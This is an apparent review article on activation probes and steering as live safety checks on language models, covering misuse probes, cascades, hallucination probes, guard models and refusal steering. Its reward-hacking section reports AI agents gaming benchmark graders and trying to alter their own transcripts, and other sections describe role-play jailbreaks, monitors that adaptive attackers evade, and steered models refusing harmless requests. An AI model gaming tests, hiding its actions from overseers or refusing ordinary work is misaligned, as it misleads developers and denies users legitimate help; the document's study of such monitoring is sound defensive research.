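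Kramár and colleagues use a running average to update an attention probe's score as each token arrives, without processing the earlier tokens again. If Z is the sum of the weights so far and A is the current score, a new token with weight e and value v changes Z to Z + e and A to A + (e/(Z + e)) × (v − A). For example, if Z = 4 and A = −1, a token with weight 1 and value 4 raises A to −1 + (1/5) × 5 = 0. The server therefore stores only two numbers per head, and it can keep them with a cached prefix.

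### Gemini probes compared with Gemini classifiers

The training set contained about 3,200 examples and no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues took the benign examples mainly from real traffic on one Google product. They took the benign prompts for validation and testing from another product, using coding requests only in the test. They also tested the probes on conversations that turn malicious over several turns, on known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and on very long prompts. They made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

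The researchers chose each probe's threshold on the validation set. For comparison, they prompted three Gemini models to classify the same requests. The table shows the share of benign prompts that each method flagged and the share of attacks that it missed:

| Method | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Overall error |
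|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Rolling-mean probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
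| Mean probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The results on long prompts matched the numerical example. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed most of them. MultiMax caught almost all of them but flagged 7.8% of benign long prompts. The rolling-mean probe kept both error rates low without training on long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.38%, but was 22 times as expensive.

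Kramár and colleagues say their best probes outperform language models at over 10,000 times lower cost. The cost advantage is plausible, since Gemini has already computed the hidden states, but their table doesn't support the accuracy claim. Their best probe trained only on short prompts has an overall error of 2.50%, higher than that of either Flash or Pro. The probes do beat Flash-Lite. The error bars are wide, and some of the test sets are small. One has 61 benign multi-turn conversations about security, of which the rolling-mean probe flagged 7 (11.48%) and Flash flagged 12 (19.67%).

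The overall error is a weighted average, with stated weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions. However, the published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weights, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the rolling-mean probe's about 4.2%, which would put the probe further behind than in the published totals. The choice of weights can change the ranking, so an operator should choose weights that match its own priorities.

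The researchers say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They tested only prompts, not the model's answers, and didn't compare their probes with ones that read every layer, as Anthropic's production classifiers do.

### Two thresholds and a larger model

Probes and language models make different mistakes, so a cascade can be more accurate than either. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Below the lower one, the system accepts the probe's verdict that the prompt is harmless, and above the upper one it treats the prompt as an attack. It sends only the prompts in between to a larger model, whose verdict then counts. If f is the share of prompts sent on, the average cost per prompt is

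C = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the probe and c₂ that of the larger model. McKenzie and colleagues use essentially the same rule, in which sending on k% of cases incurs k% of the larger monitor's cost.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts a day, including 100 attacks, and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9. The probe might sort them like this:

| Probe score | Benign prompts | Attacks | What happens |
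|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 91,890 | 10 | Accepted |
| Between 0.2 and 0.9 | 7,950 | 50 | Larger model decides |
| 0.9 and above | 60 | 40 | Flagged |

If the larger model catches 45 of the 50 attacks it receives and wrongly flags 40 benign prompts, the cascade catches 85 attacks in total, with 100 false alarms. At the same error rates, running the larger model on all traffic would catch 90 attacks but raise about 500 false alarms. If the larger model costs $1 per 1,000 prompts and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, the cascade costs $8.01 a day, compared with $100 for running the larger model on all traffic.

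In Kramár and colleagues' main figure, their cascade made the fewest errors when it sent on 8% of queries, the share used in this example. They report in an appendix that the same setting sends on about 3%, so the true share is uncertain. They also report a cheaper setting, at which a cascade with Flash has a lower error than Flash alone for roughly a fiftieth of the cost. If every prompt cost the same to check, that would mean sending on about 2% of prompts, which would cost $2 a day in the example. In practice, long prompts cost more, so the share of prompts sent on can differ from the share of the cost.

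The cascade's advantage depends on which cases the probe sends to Flash, the larger model. To estimate error bars, Kramár and colleagues average the two methods' errors in proportion to the cases each one handles. With 8% of cases sent to Flash, this gives 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, which is worse than Flash alone. The measured cascade did better than Flash alone because Flash handles the cases where the probe is most likely to be wrong, and the probe correctly classifies some of the remaining cases that Flash would get wrong.

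McKenzie and colleagues instead treated the k% of conversations with probe scores closest to the median as uncertain. They sent these to the larger monitor and averaged its scores with the probe's. Using a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 40% of cases worked as well as using it on all of them. In their balanced test sets, the median lies between the two classes. In live traffic that is 99.9% harmless, the median would be the score of an ordinary harmless conversation, so the cascade would waste the larger model on easy cases. The researchers don't recommend this rule for deployment.

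A cascade also makes delays uneven. Most users would wait only for the probe, but users would also wait for the larger model when the probe's result is uncertain. The service could avoid this extra wait by starting to answer before the larger model finishes and stopping later if necessary.

### Invented facts in long answers

To catch an error like the warranty assistant's invented section 7.4 during generation, a probe has to read the answer as the model writes it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to detect invented entities, their term for names, dates, citations and similar details. A probe can score an entity as soon as its tokens appear, whereas checking a whole claim would usually mean waiting for the end of a sentence.

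To obtain labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers. They then trained a linear probe on a layer 95% of the way through the model. Only part of an invented phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so during training they gradually shifted the emphasis from every token in the phrase to its highest-scoring token.

They also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the model's earlier layers. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own tokens. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning.

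| Method | AUROC | Invented entities caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% |

The probes did almost as well on medical questions not seen in training. But a 10% false positive rate is high for this purpose because it applies to each entity. In a long answer with 30 correct entities, the probe would wrongly flag three on average, and if errors are independent, 96% of such answers would contain at least one false alarm.

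Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also inserted known errors into text based on Wikipedia, and their labelling system found 81% of them but wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. A perfect probe would therefore still disagree with many of the test labels.

Unlike a linear probe, the LoRA adapters alter the model's hidden states and can change its answer. The researchers limited these changes by penalising shifts in the next-token probabilities during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, the penalised version reached an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe, and the model kept its score on a general knowledge test. An operator who uses it is still serving a slightly different model, which needs its own testing.

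Obeso and colleagues also tested the probe as an in-path check on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. When any token's score passed a threshold, the system stopped generating and gave an "I don't know" response. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. The researchers conclude that the probes aren't reliable enough for production.

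The probe reads a generated token's hidden state, which the engine computes only in the next pass. When streaming, the server would therefore have to release each token one pass late to stop the customer from seeing "7.4". Few users would notice the 25-millisecond delay.

The warranty error also differs from most of the training examples because it contradicts a document in the prompt. The researchers don't explicitly target such errors or false relationships between real entities. But their probes also detected incorrect mathematical answers, with an AUROC of 0.88 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the probes may respond to something broader than invented names. A retailer would still need to test the probes on answers based on its own documents.

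In a further experiment, probes detected made-up statements in text written by other models. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own text. This suggests that the probes mostly recognise false statements as a well-informed reader would, rather than detecting an internal sign that the model is making something up. Reading the generating model's own hidden states still avoids running a second model.

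### Reward hacking in AI agents

An AI agent can also pass every automatic test without doing what its developer wanted. Reward hacking means gaming the score in this way, for instance by exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks.

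Goodfire looked for an internal signal by computing a difference between average hidden states, as for a steering vector, on simple synthetic code examples. It then searched internet text for the passages that most activated the resulting direction, to find out what the direction represents. One passage was about computers that manufacturers design to do well in speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages have little in common with the code examples apart from the idea of cheating, so the direction is less likely to represent merely a feature of the code.

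According to Goodfire, probes for this signal catch cases that graders miss when reading the agent's chain of thought. This could be an advantage because some agents in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face tried to alter their own transcripts. The probes would also let a developer pause a run while the cheating is in progress.

These are a company's claims about its own method, and it defines reward hacking broadly, to include copying a remembered solution when the instructions say to solve the problem independently, and even reasoning about hidden tests. A probe could detect such reasoning without being able to tell whether the agent went on to cheat. The high rates of reward hacking also make detection look easier than it would be where reward hacking is rarer. A probe that catches 80% of reward hacking with a false positive rate of 10% would be right in 95% of its alarms if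 70% of runs contained reward hacking, but in only 7% if 1% of runs did.

### Replacing a separate safety classifier

Many services run a separate guard model that checks each prompt before the main model answers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) tested whether a probe on the main model can do this job in the same forward pass. The probes summarise all the tokens within every layer, then combine the layer summaries into one vector, which a linear classifier labels as safe or unsafe.

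The simplest version takes an average or maximum at both stages. A second version uses about 100,000 parameters to learn a weight for each token and layer, and a third uses full attention with up to 35 million parameters. The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of harmful prompts that the check catches.

| Check | F1 on ToxicChat, trained on the same dataset | F1 on ToxicChat, trained on other data | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
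|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | – | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Simple pooling probe | 73.5 | 53.3 | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Learned-weight probe | 80.5 | 64.8 | 31 ms | 6.7 GB |
| Full-attention probe | 84.5 | 72.9 | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
| ToxicChat-T5 (780 million parameters) | 82.2 | – | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | – | 70.8 | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |

The full-attention probe matched or beat the guard models on accuracy while using much less time and memory. On WildGuardMix, a larger safety dataset, it scored 88.6, slightly below WildGuard's 88.9. The three probes ranked in the same order on ToxicChat with two mixture-of-experts models.

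The timing test favours the probes in some ways. The main model had only three billion parameters, so WildGuard was more than twice its size. With a 70-billion-parameter main model, the relative saving from using probes would be far smaller. The test also ran the guard model before the main model, although a service could run them in parallel on separate GPUs and release the answer when both finish. Running them in parallel would avoid much of the delay but wouldn't save any memory.

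The full-attention probe's 52% overhead overstates the delay a user would notice, because each test produced only one token and the probe reads the prompt only once. The extra 14 milliseconds would add about 0.3% to a five-second answer. It would matter more to a service that processes many long prompts and produces very short answers.

The drop from 84.5 to 72.9 is a bigger concern. Both figures come from tests on ToxicChat, but the probe that scored 72.9 was trained on WildGuardMix. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes may fail silently on kinds of harm missing from their training data. They suggest that a dedicated guard model may still be needed where threats change quickly.

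### Raw activations, prompted probes and SAE features

A probe can also read signals other than the hidden states the model produces while answering. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared several options on a version of GPT-4o. They tested these options on passages that experts had labelled for harassment and violence, correct and incorrect answers to SimpleQA questions, and positive and negative film reviews.

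In prompted probing, the monitoring system shows the model the conversation again and adds a question, such as whether the conversation contains violence. A probe then classifies the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, rather than its "Yes" or "No" answer. The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information in that hidden state, so the probe needs fewer labelled examples.

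Asking the model a question about a conversation requires another forward pass over the conversation, which removes much of a probe's compute savings. When an operator checks for several problems, placing the questions after the conversation reduces the extra computation, because the model can process the conversation once for all of them. For a 1,000-token conversation and five questions of 40 tokens each, the model would process 1,000 + 5 × 40 = 1,200 additional tokens. If each question came before the conversation, it would process 5 × 1,040 = 5,200.

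The SAE method instead uses computation during training. Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about half a million features, took each feature's highest value across the passage and kept the features that differed most between the two classes. A linear classifier then used these features, and about 1,000 worked well. Because the features have a fixed activation threshold, a server would need to keep only the encoder rows for the chosen ones.

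Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probes when the operator can spare the extra computation, and SAE features otherwise, since these outperformed probes on raw hidden states. Asking the model was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do much better with enough training data. They acknowledge that other researchers have found little or no benefit from SAE features in many settings unless those researchers also took the maximum across tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from how the method combines tokens, and the Gemini tests suggest that this choice can matter a great deal.

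Tillman and Mossing's results also seem to conflict with those of McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes needed examples from the deployment setting to beat a prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues offer two explanations: Tillman and Mossing trained their probes on real data closer to the test data, and McKenzie and colleagues put more work into their baseline's prompts. An operator with a few hundred labelled examples from its own service is in a better position to use a probe than one with only synthetic data.

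### From labelled tests to live traffic

The share of problem cases in a test set affects how useful a check appears. In McKenzie and colleagues' balanced test sets, 98% of the probe's alarms would be correct at a false positive rate of 1%. If only one case in a thousand were a problem, as assumed for the warranty assistant, 4% would be correct at the same false positive rate. Operators can correct for this if they know how common the problem is, but they often use the check to find that out.

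Researchers also tend to remove difficult cases. McKenzie and colleagues discarded conversations that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous or couldn't label confidently, but a live check has to score those too. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, the probe may partly have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o's labels agreed substantially with human labels, which makes this less worrying for clear cases.

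Measuring very low error rates requires large test sets. The attention probe on Gemini flagged none of the 812 long benign prompts, but a probe with an actual false positive rate of 0.37% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that size. At 100,000 long benign prompts a day, that rate would produce 370 false alarms a day. The 33,132 short benign prompts give a far more precise estimate, but only for traffic similar to the coding requests in that set.

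Live traffic also changes after the test. Users find new tasks for the model, the company revises its standing instructions, and attackers try new wordings. A fixed test set can't include problems nobody has thought of yet, and a probe for cyberattacks isn't designed to detect a new kind of fraud.

An operator can measure some of this by running a probe on live traffic for a few weeks without acting on its alarms. People can then review the flagged cases to estimate how many are false, and the cases they label can be used to improve the probe, as deployment examples did for McKenzie and colleagues' probes. Missed cases are much harder to count. If a probe misses ten problems in 100,000 conversations, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations to expect to find one. They could concentrate on conversations that score just below the threshold, but they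 would then overlook problems that the probe scores very low.

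## Controlled tests of steering as a live correction

When a probe detects an invented warranty clause, the retailer can block the answer, but the customer then gets no help. The retailer could instead use steering to change the rest of the answer while the model is writing it. Controlled tests measure how much steering changes the intended behaviour, and some also measure its effect on the model's other abilities.

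### Making a steering vector and choosing its strength

In its basic form, steering replaces a hidden state h with h' = h + αv. The vector v is usually the average hidden state on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it.

Suppose the retailer wants the assistant to admit when the warranty doesn't mention something, and each hidden state has only two numbers. Two answers that admit this have hidden states (5, 2) and (7, 4), which average (6, 3). Two answers that invent a clause have (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The difference, v, is (4, 0). The second number takes the same values, 2 and 4, in both groups, so it cancels out. Developers often scale v to length 1, which here gives (1, 0).

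The strength α is harder to choose. Models such as Llama rescale the hidden state before each attention step and each MLP, so a large addition in one direction shrinks everything else. For a hidden state of (3, 4), this happens:

| α | Steered hidden state | Wanted behaviour after rescaling | Everything else after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
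| 4 | (7, 4) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 20 | (23, 4) | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In a real model, "everything else" includes the sentence's grammar and the customer's question. At α = 20, the assistant might keep admitting that the warranty doesn't address the issue but lose track of what the customer asked about the dishwasher.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, found this trade-off with every method it tested at different strengths. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following instructions. Steering earlier layers too strongly also weakened the intended effect.

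Tests with very short outputs can miss this damage. Desai and colleagues report that their models' preferences shifted steadily as α rose, but they measured this on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. They warn that steering too strongly can make longer text less fluent.

### Steering every request

The simplest policy is to leave steering on all the time. A company might do this if fine-tuning had made its model too flattering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes persona vectors, which a developer can extract automatically from a written description of a trait. Adding a trait's vector with a negative α suppresses the trait without retraining the model.

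In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built a broader vector of this kind. The work came from two fellowship programmes, one run by Anthropic. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B) answer questions both normally and while playing 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. The Assistant Axis is the average hidden state in normal answers minus the average in role-play. A hidden state's projection on this axis, ⟨h, v⟩, measures how close the model is to its normal manner.

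The researchers then gave the models 1,100 jailbreak prompts that told them to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, 65–89% of these prompts produced harmful answers. Steering towards the Assistant end of the axis significantly reduced that share. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, and some refused slightly more often.

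Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, ran a similar test, combining a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering Qwen3-32B at α = 0.75 cut the rate of harmful assistance from 51.1% to 22.9%. They set α relative to the average length of a hidden state, so the added vector was probably about three quarters as long as the hidden state, which is strong steering. Answers counted as harmful only if they gave clear and useful help, so garbled answers would also have lowered the rate.

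Constant steering also affects users whose requests need no correction. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) applied a refusal vector to every request and found that models also refused harmless prompts. For example, one small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee and colleagues' solution is the conditional refusal method that ORIGAMI runs inside vLLM. They made the refusal vector from 100 ordinary instructions, each followed by 100 pairs of openings such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". For the condition vector c, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and as many harmless ones. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most, instead of subtracting averages.

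The trigger is based on the absolute cosine similarity of h and c. A search over the training examples determines the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, an eight-billion-parameter model, the search gave layer 7, with similarities below 0.048 counting as harmful. Once the trigger fires, the engine adds the refusal vector in every later pass.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. They also ran two models with stronger safety training, without steering, as a reference:

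| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 76.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, unsteered | 88.4% | 3.0% |

Conditional steering brought weakly protected models to about the level of the reference models without retraining. But if 100 of 100,000 daily requests are harmful, the steered Qwen model would refuse about 45 more harmful requests and about 2,200 more harmless ones than it would without steering. The harmless test prompts were fairly easy, because they came from the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training prompts. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix would be a harder test.

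The main advantage of conditional steering over constant steering is that it leaves the hidden states unchanged for requests that never trigger the condition, so any loss of ability should be limited to those that do. The operator can also reduce the harm from a false trigger by choosing a milder correction, because mistakenly making an answer more cautious does less damage than mistakenly refusing to answer.

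Operators can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They can also reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything outside one subject. Reversing a condition worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the refused ones. A retailer that wants its assistant to discuss only dishwashers might therefore have trouble excluding questions about washing machines.

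*ALTSTEER* (2026) summarises three later methods that change different parts of the design. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength to the input, and SafeSwitch uses a trained probe as the trigger. AlphaSteer learns a change that depends on the hidden state, with a mathematical constraint intended to keep it close to zero for benign inputs. ALTSTEER's own method steers the model towards a refusal and then towards a constructive alternative within the same answer. That would suit the retailer, which would rather direct the customer to a service centre than simply refuse.

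### Capping the projection on the Assistant Axis

A model can also leave its normal range gradually, with no single prompt for a trigger to detect. Lu and colleagues used other language models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their normal manner in coding and writing tasks but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, harmful answers were more common after the model had moved away from the Assistant end (r = 0.39–0.52).

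Activation capping corrects only the hidden states that have moved too far. Lu and colleagues use this rule:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted projection. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 3. A hidden state of (5, 4) has a projection of 5 and stays the same. A hidden state of (1, 4) has a projection of 1, so the rule adds 2v and produces (3, 4). Ordinary steering with α = 2 would change both states.

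Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers and layers 56 to 71 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80. These settings reduced harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%. For example, if 80% of the jailbreaks worked without capping, about 32% would still work with it.

The researchers measured ability on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved the scores. This is the best evidence here that steering can leave other abilities intact. However, they tried many combinations of layers and caps and seem to have picked the best one using the same tests, so the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new tests.

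Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with the same user messages. In one, a simulated user in distress told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the uncapped model endorsed the idea. The capped model recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases illustrate the method but are too few to estimate how often capping would help real users.

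The choice of τ affects how often capping intervenes. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their calibration data, which they say is roughly the average for normal Assistant answers. If normal answers are spread evenly around that average, the cap would alter about half of them slightly. The 25th percentile also seems low for the Assistant's average, since most of the calibration data was role-play, which should score lower on the axis. A developer who copies the method should check the cap against the model's ordinary answers and not rely on the percentile alone.

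Calibrating the cap is harder when a model serves several languages. Yoo and colleagues computed the axis separately in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, and its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. With a cap calibrated in English, the model's average normal state was above the threshold only in English. A company using that cap would therefore steer ordinary conversations in the other 30 languages, with the largest changes in languages that have little training text. These results rely on machine translations that nobody checked by hand.

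Steering with each language's own axis instead of the English one made only a small difference. It lowered harmful assistance by a further 1.8 percentage points at α = 0.25, and the difference was not significant at higher strengths. Setting a separate threshold for each language therefore looks more urgent than computing a separate axis for each.

Lu and colleagues used three dense models that either had no reasoning training or ran with reasoning switched off. Mixture-of-experts models and models that reason at length may need different layers and caps.

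### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

An operator may not need steering, because an instruction in the prompt is simpler and often works better. Wu and colleagues compared prompting with steering on two small Gemma models, using each method to get the models to include 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for using the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

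They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text:

| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to hidden states) | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

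Prompting clearly outperformed steering, and its lead grew with model size. It scored around 0.7 on the two-billion-parameter model and 1.07 on the nine-billion-parameter one, while most steering methods gained little or nothing. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst tools for steering. An operator with a good probe therefore can't assume that adding the probe's weights to the hidden state will correct the problem it detects.

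Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark understated the performance of SAEs. They matched features to the tags that users had given posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. With this method, SAE features scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs, because the method keeps only the best matches between features and tags. Wu and colleagues started from a list of concepts, which is closer to the situation of an operator who has a particular fault to fix.

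Jørgensen and Hansen steer by fixing one feature's activation at a chosen value α and adding back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If h is the model's original activation vector, z is the feature's current activation and d is its decoder row, the result is h' = h + (α − z)d. With the type of SAE they used, an operator would therefore need only that feature's encoder weights and decoder row, which would avoid most of the overhead of serving a full SAE.

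How steering compares with prompting also depends on the task, since working the Golden Gate Bridge into an unrelated answer is very different from refusing a harmful request. When Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one subject, conditional steering beat a prompt in most categories. But they used small models from 2024 or earlier, and larger models generally follow such prompts better.

Prompting and steering may also be closely related. In Latent Space's podcast interview *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Mark Bissell of Goodfire describes research that converts between them. The researchers could predict from steering experiments how many examples in a prompt it would take to jailbreak a model. If this holds more widely, the choice between prompting and steering will often depend on convenience.

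### Correcting an answer that has already started

Steering is most convenient once generation is under way. The engine can apply a vector to one request at the next token and remove it later. If an instruction were added to the start of the prompt at that point, the engine would have to reprocess the whole conversation, up to 2,200 tokens in the warranty exchange, because every later token's keys and values depend on the instruction. Adding the instruction at the end avoids this but puts it in the middle of the model's sentence. Steering also adds no text that a user could ask the model to ignore.

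This advantage doesn't apply before the answer starts, since an operator can easily give each request its own prompt. vLLM can also apply a different LoRA adapter to each request. Wu and colleagues steered entire answers, so their benchmark doesn't measure how well steering corrects one partway through.

When steering starts in the middle of an answer, the KV cache still holds keys and values from the unsteered tokens, so the model continues to attend to its earlier mistake. If the assistant has already written "section 7.4", steering can make it more cautious from then on, but the customer has still seen the false clause. To prevent this, the engine would have to hold back the token and generate it again. After steering is switched off, keys and values from the steered tokens remain in the cache and can continue to influence the answer.

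### Ember and the Kimi K2 demonstration

In December 2024, Goodfire began offering steering as a hosted service with Ember, an interface to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Developers could raise or lower SAE features themselves, or describe what they wanted in a short prompt and let Ember choose the features and strengths. Goodfire also built a version that turned up a refusal feature when it detected a jailbreak. It claimed this made the model far more robust "without affecting performance, latency or cost", but gave no figures in its announcement. By April 2025, Goodfire was describing this use of Ember as an early application and Ember itself as a more general platform.

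Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, later acknowledged in the Latent Space interview that steering through the company's first interface worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning. This matches Wu and colleagues' results.

In the same interview, Bissell steered Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, while it was working. He asked it to find a bug in SGLang's code and then switched on a feature for Gen Z slang. After a short delay, the style of its reasoning and answers changed, and the model could still call tools. It ran on a modified version of SGLang.

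The demonstration shows that an operator can switch on steering partway through a task on a model of this size. Bissell called it "pretty hacky", and he didn't measure whether the model became worse at finding bugs. Slang is also easy to notice and harmless if it goes wrong, but to correct an invented fact, the model must produce the right information or admit that it doesn't have it. Deng said that Goodfire wants steering to be useful for more than style, but that tasks such as legal reasoning need much more sophisticated interventions.

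Neither the Ember announcement nor the interview documents steering as a standing control in a public product. The production use that Deng describes, at the Japanese retailer Rakuten, reads the model's internals to detect private data but doesn't steer the model. Asked about a production use for steering, she said the eventual product wasn't clear. Lu and colleagues list deploying activation capping in production as an open challenge. Companies don't have to disclose such controls, so a company could be using steering without saying so.

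## Tests of whether checks stay valid under serving conditions

Developers usually train a probe on hidden states extracted offline, by running each full text through one copy of the model at one batch size and in one number format. A serving engine changes the batch at every pass, skips tokens it has already processed (prefix caching) and may draft tokens that it later discards. The company may also compress or fine-tune the model and keep the old probe. Tests of these differences suggest that rounding is nearly harmless, but that prefix caching and fine-tuning can disable a probe without an error message.

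### Rounding and batch size

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In bfloat16, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each result rounds back down, whereas adding 1 and 1 first and then 256 gives 258. GPU kernels reduce this error by adding in a more precise format, but they don't remove it. Many kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the hidden states of one customer's prompt depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

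Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested whether batch size and number format affect probes. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained the probes at a batch size of 4, then tested them at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in up to three number formats.

In bfloat16, changing only the batch size shifted the hidden states by 0.5–1.3%. This had almost no effect on probes that read the last prompt token. Across all changes of batch size and number format, their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and about one verdict in 1,300 changed. In 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

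The same change of batch size in bfloat16 altered 0.14% of the probes' verdicts but 2.1% of the first tokens that the models generated. A probe separates two classes that are usually far apart, while a model selects from more than 100,000 tokens, and the top two often have nearly equal scores. The 20th token differed between the two runs in a quarter of cases.

Khatri separated this second effect from rounding by comparing cases where the generated text matched with cases where it didn't:

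| Token the probe read | Verdicts changed, all cases | Same generated text | Different generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Most of these changes did not show up in average accuracy. At the 20th token, it changed by 0.31 points, because about as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other. An operator who wants to know whether two servers agree should therefore compare them verdict by verdict.

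A changed verdict isn't always an error. In Khatri's tests, the correct label depended only on the original message, so one of two conflicting verdicts had to be wrong. But a probe for invented facts evaluates the answer itself, so different verdicts on two different answers may both be correct. An engineer investigating an alarm should therefore run the stored answer through the model as part of the prompt instead of generating it again. Khatri also suggests batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size.

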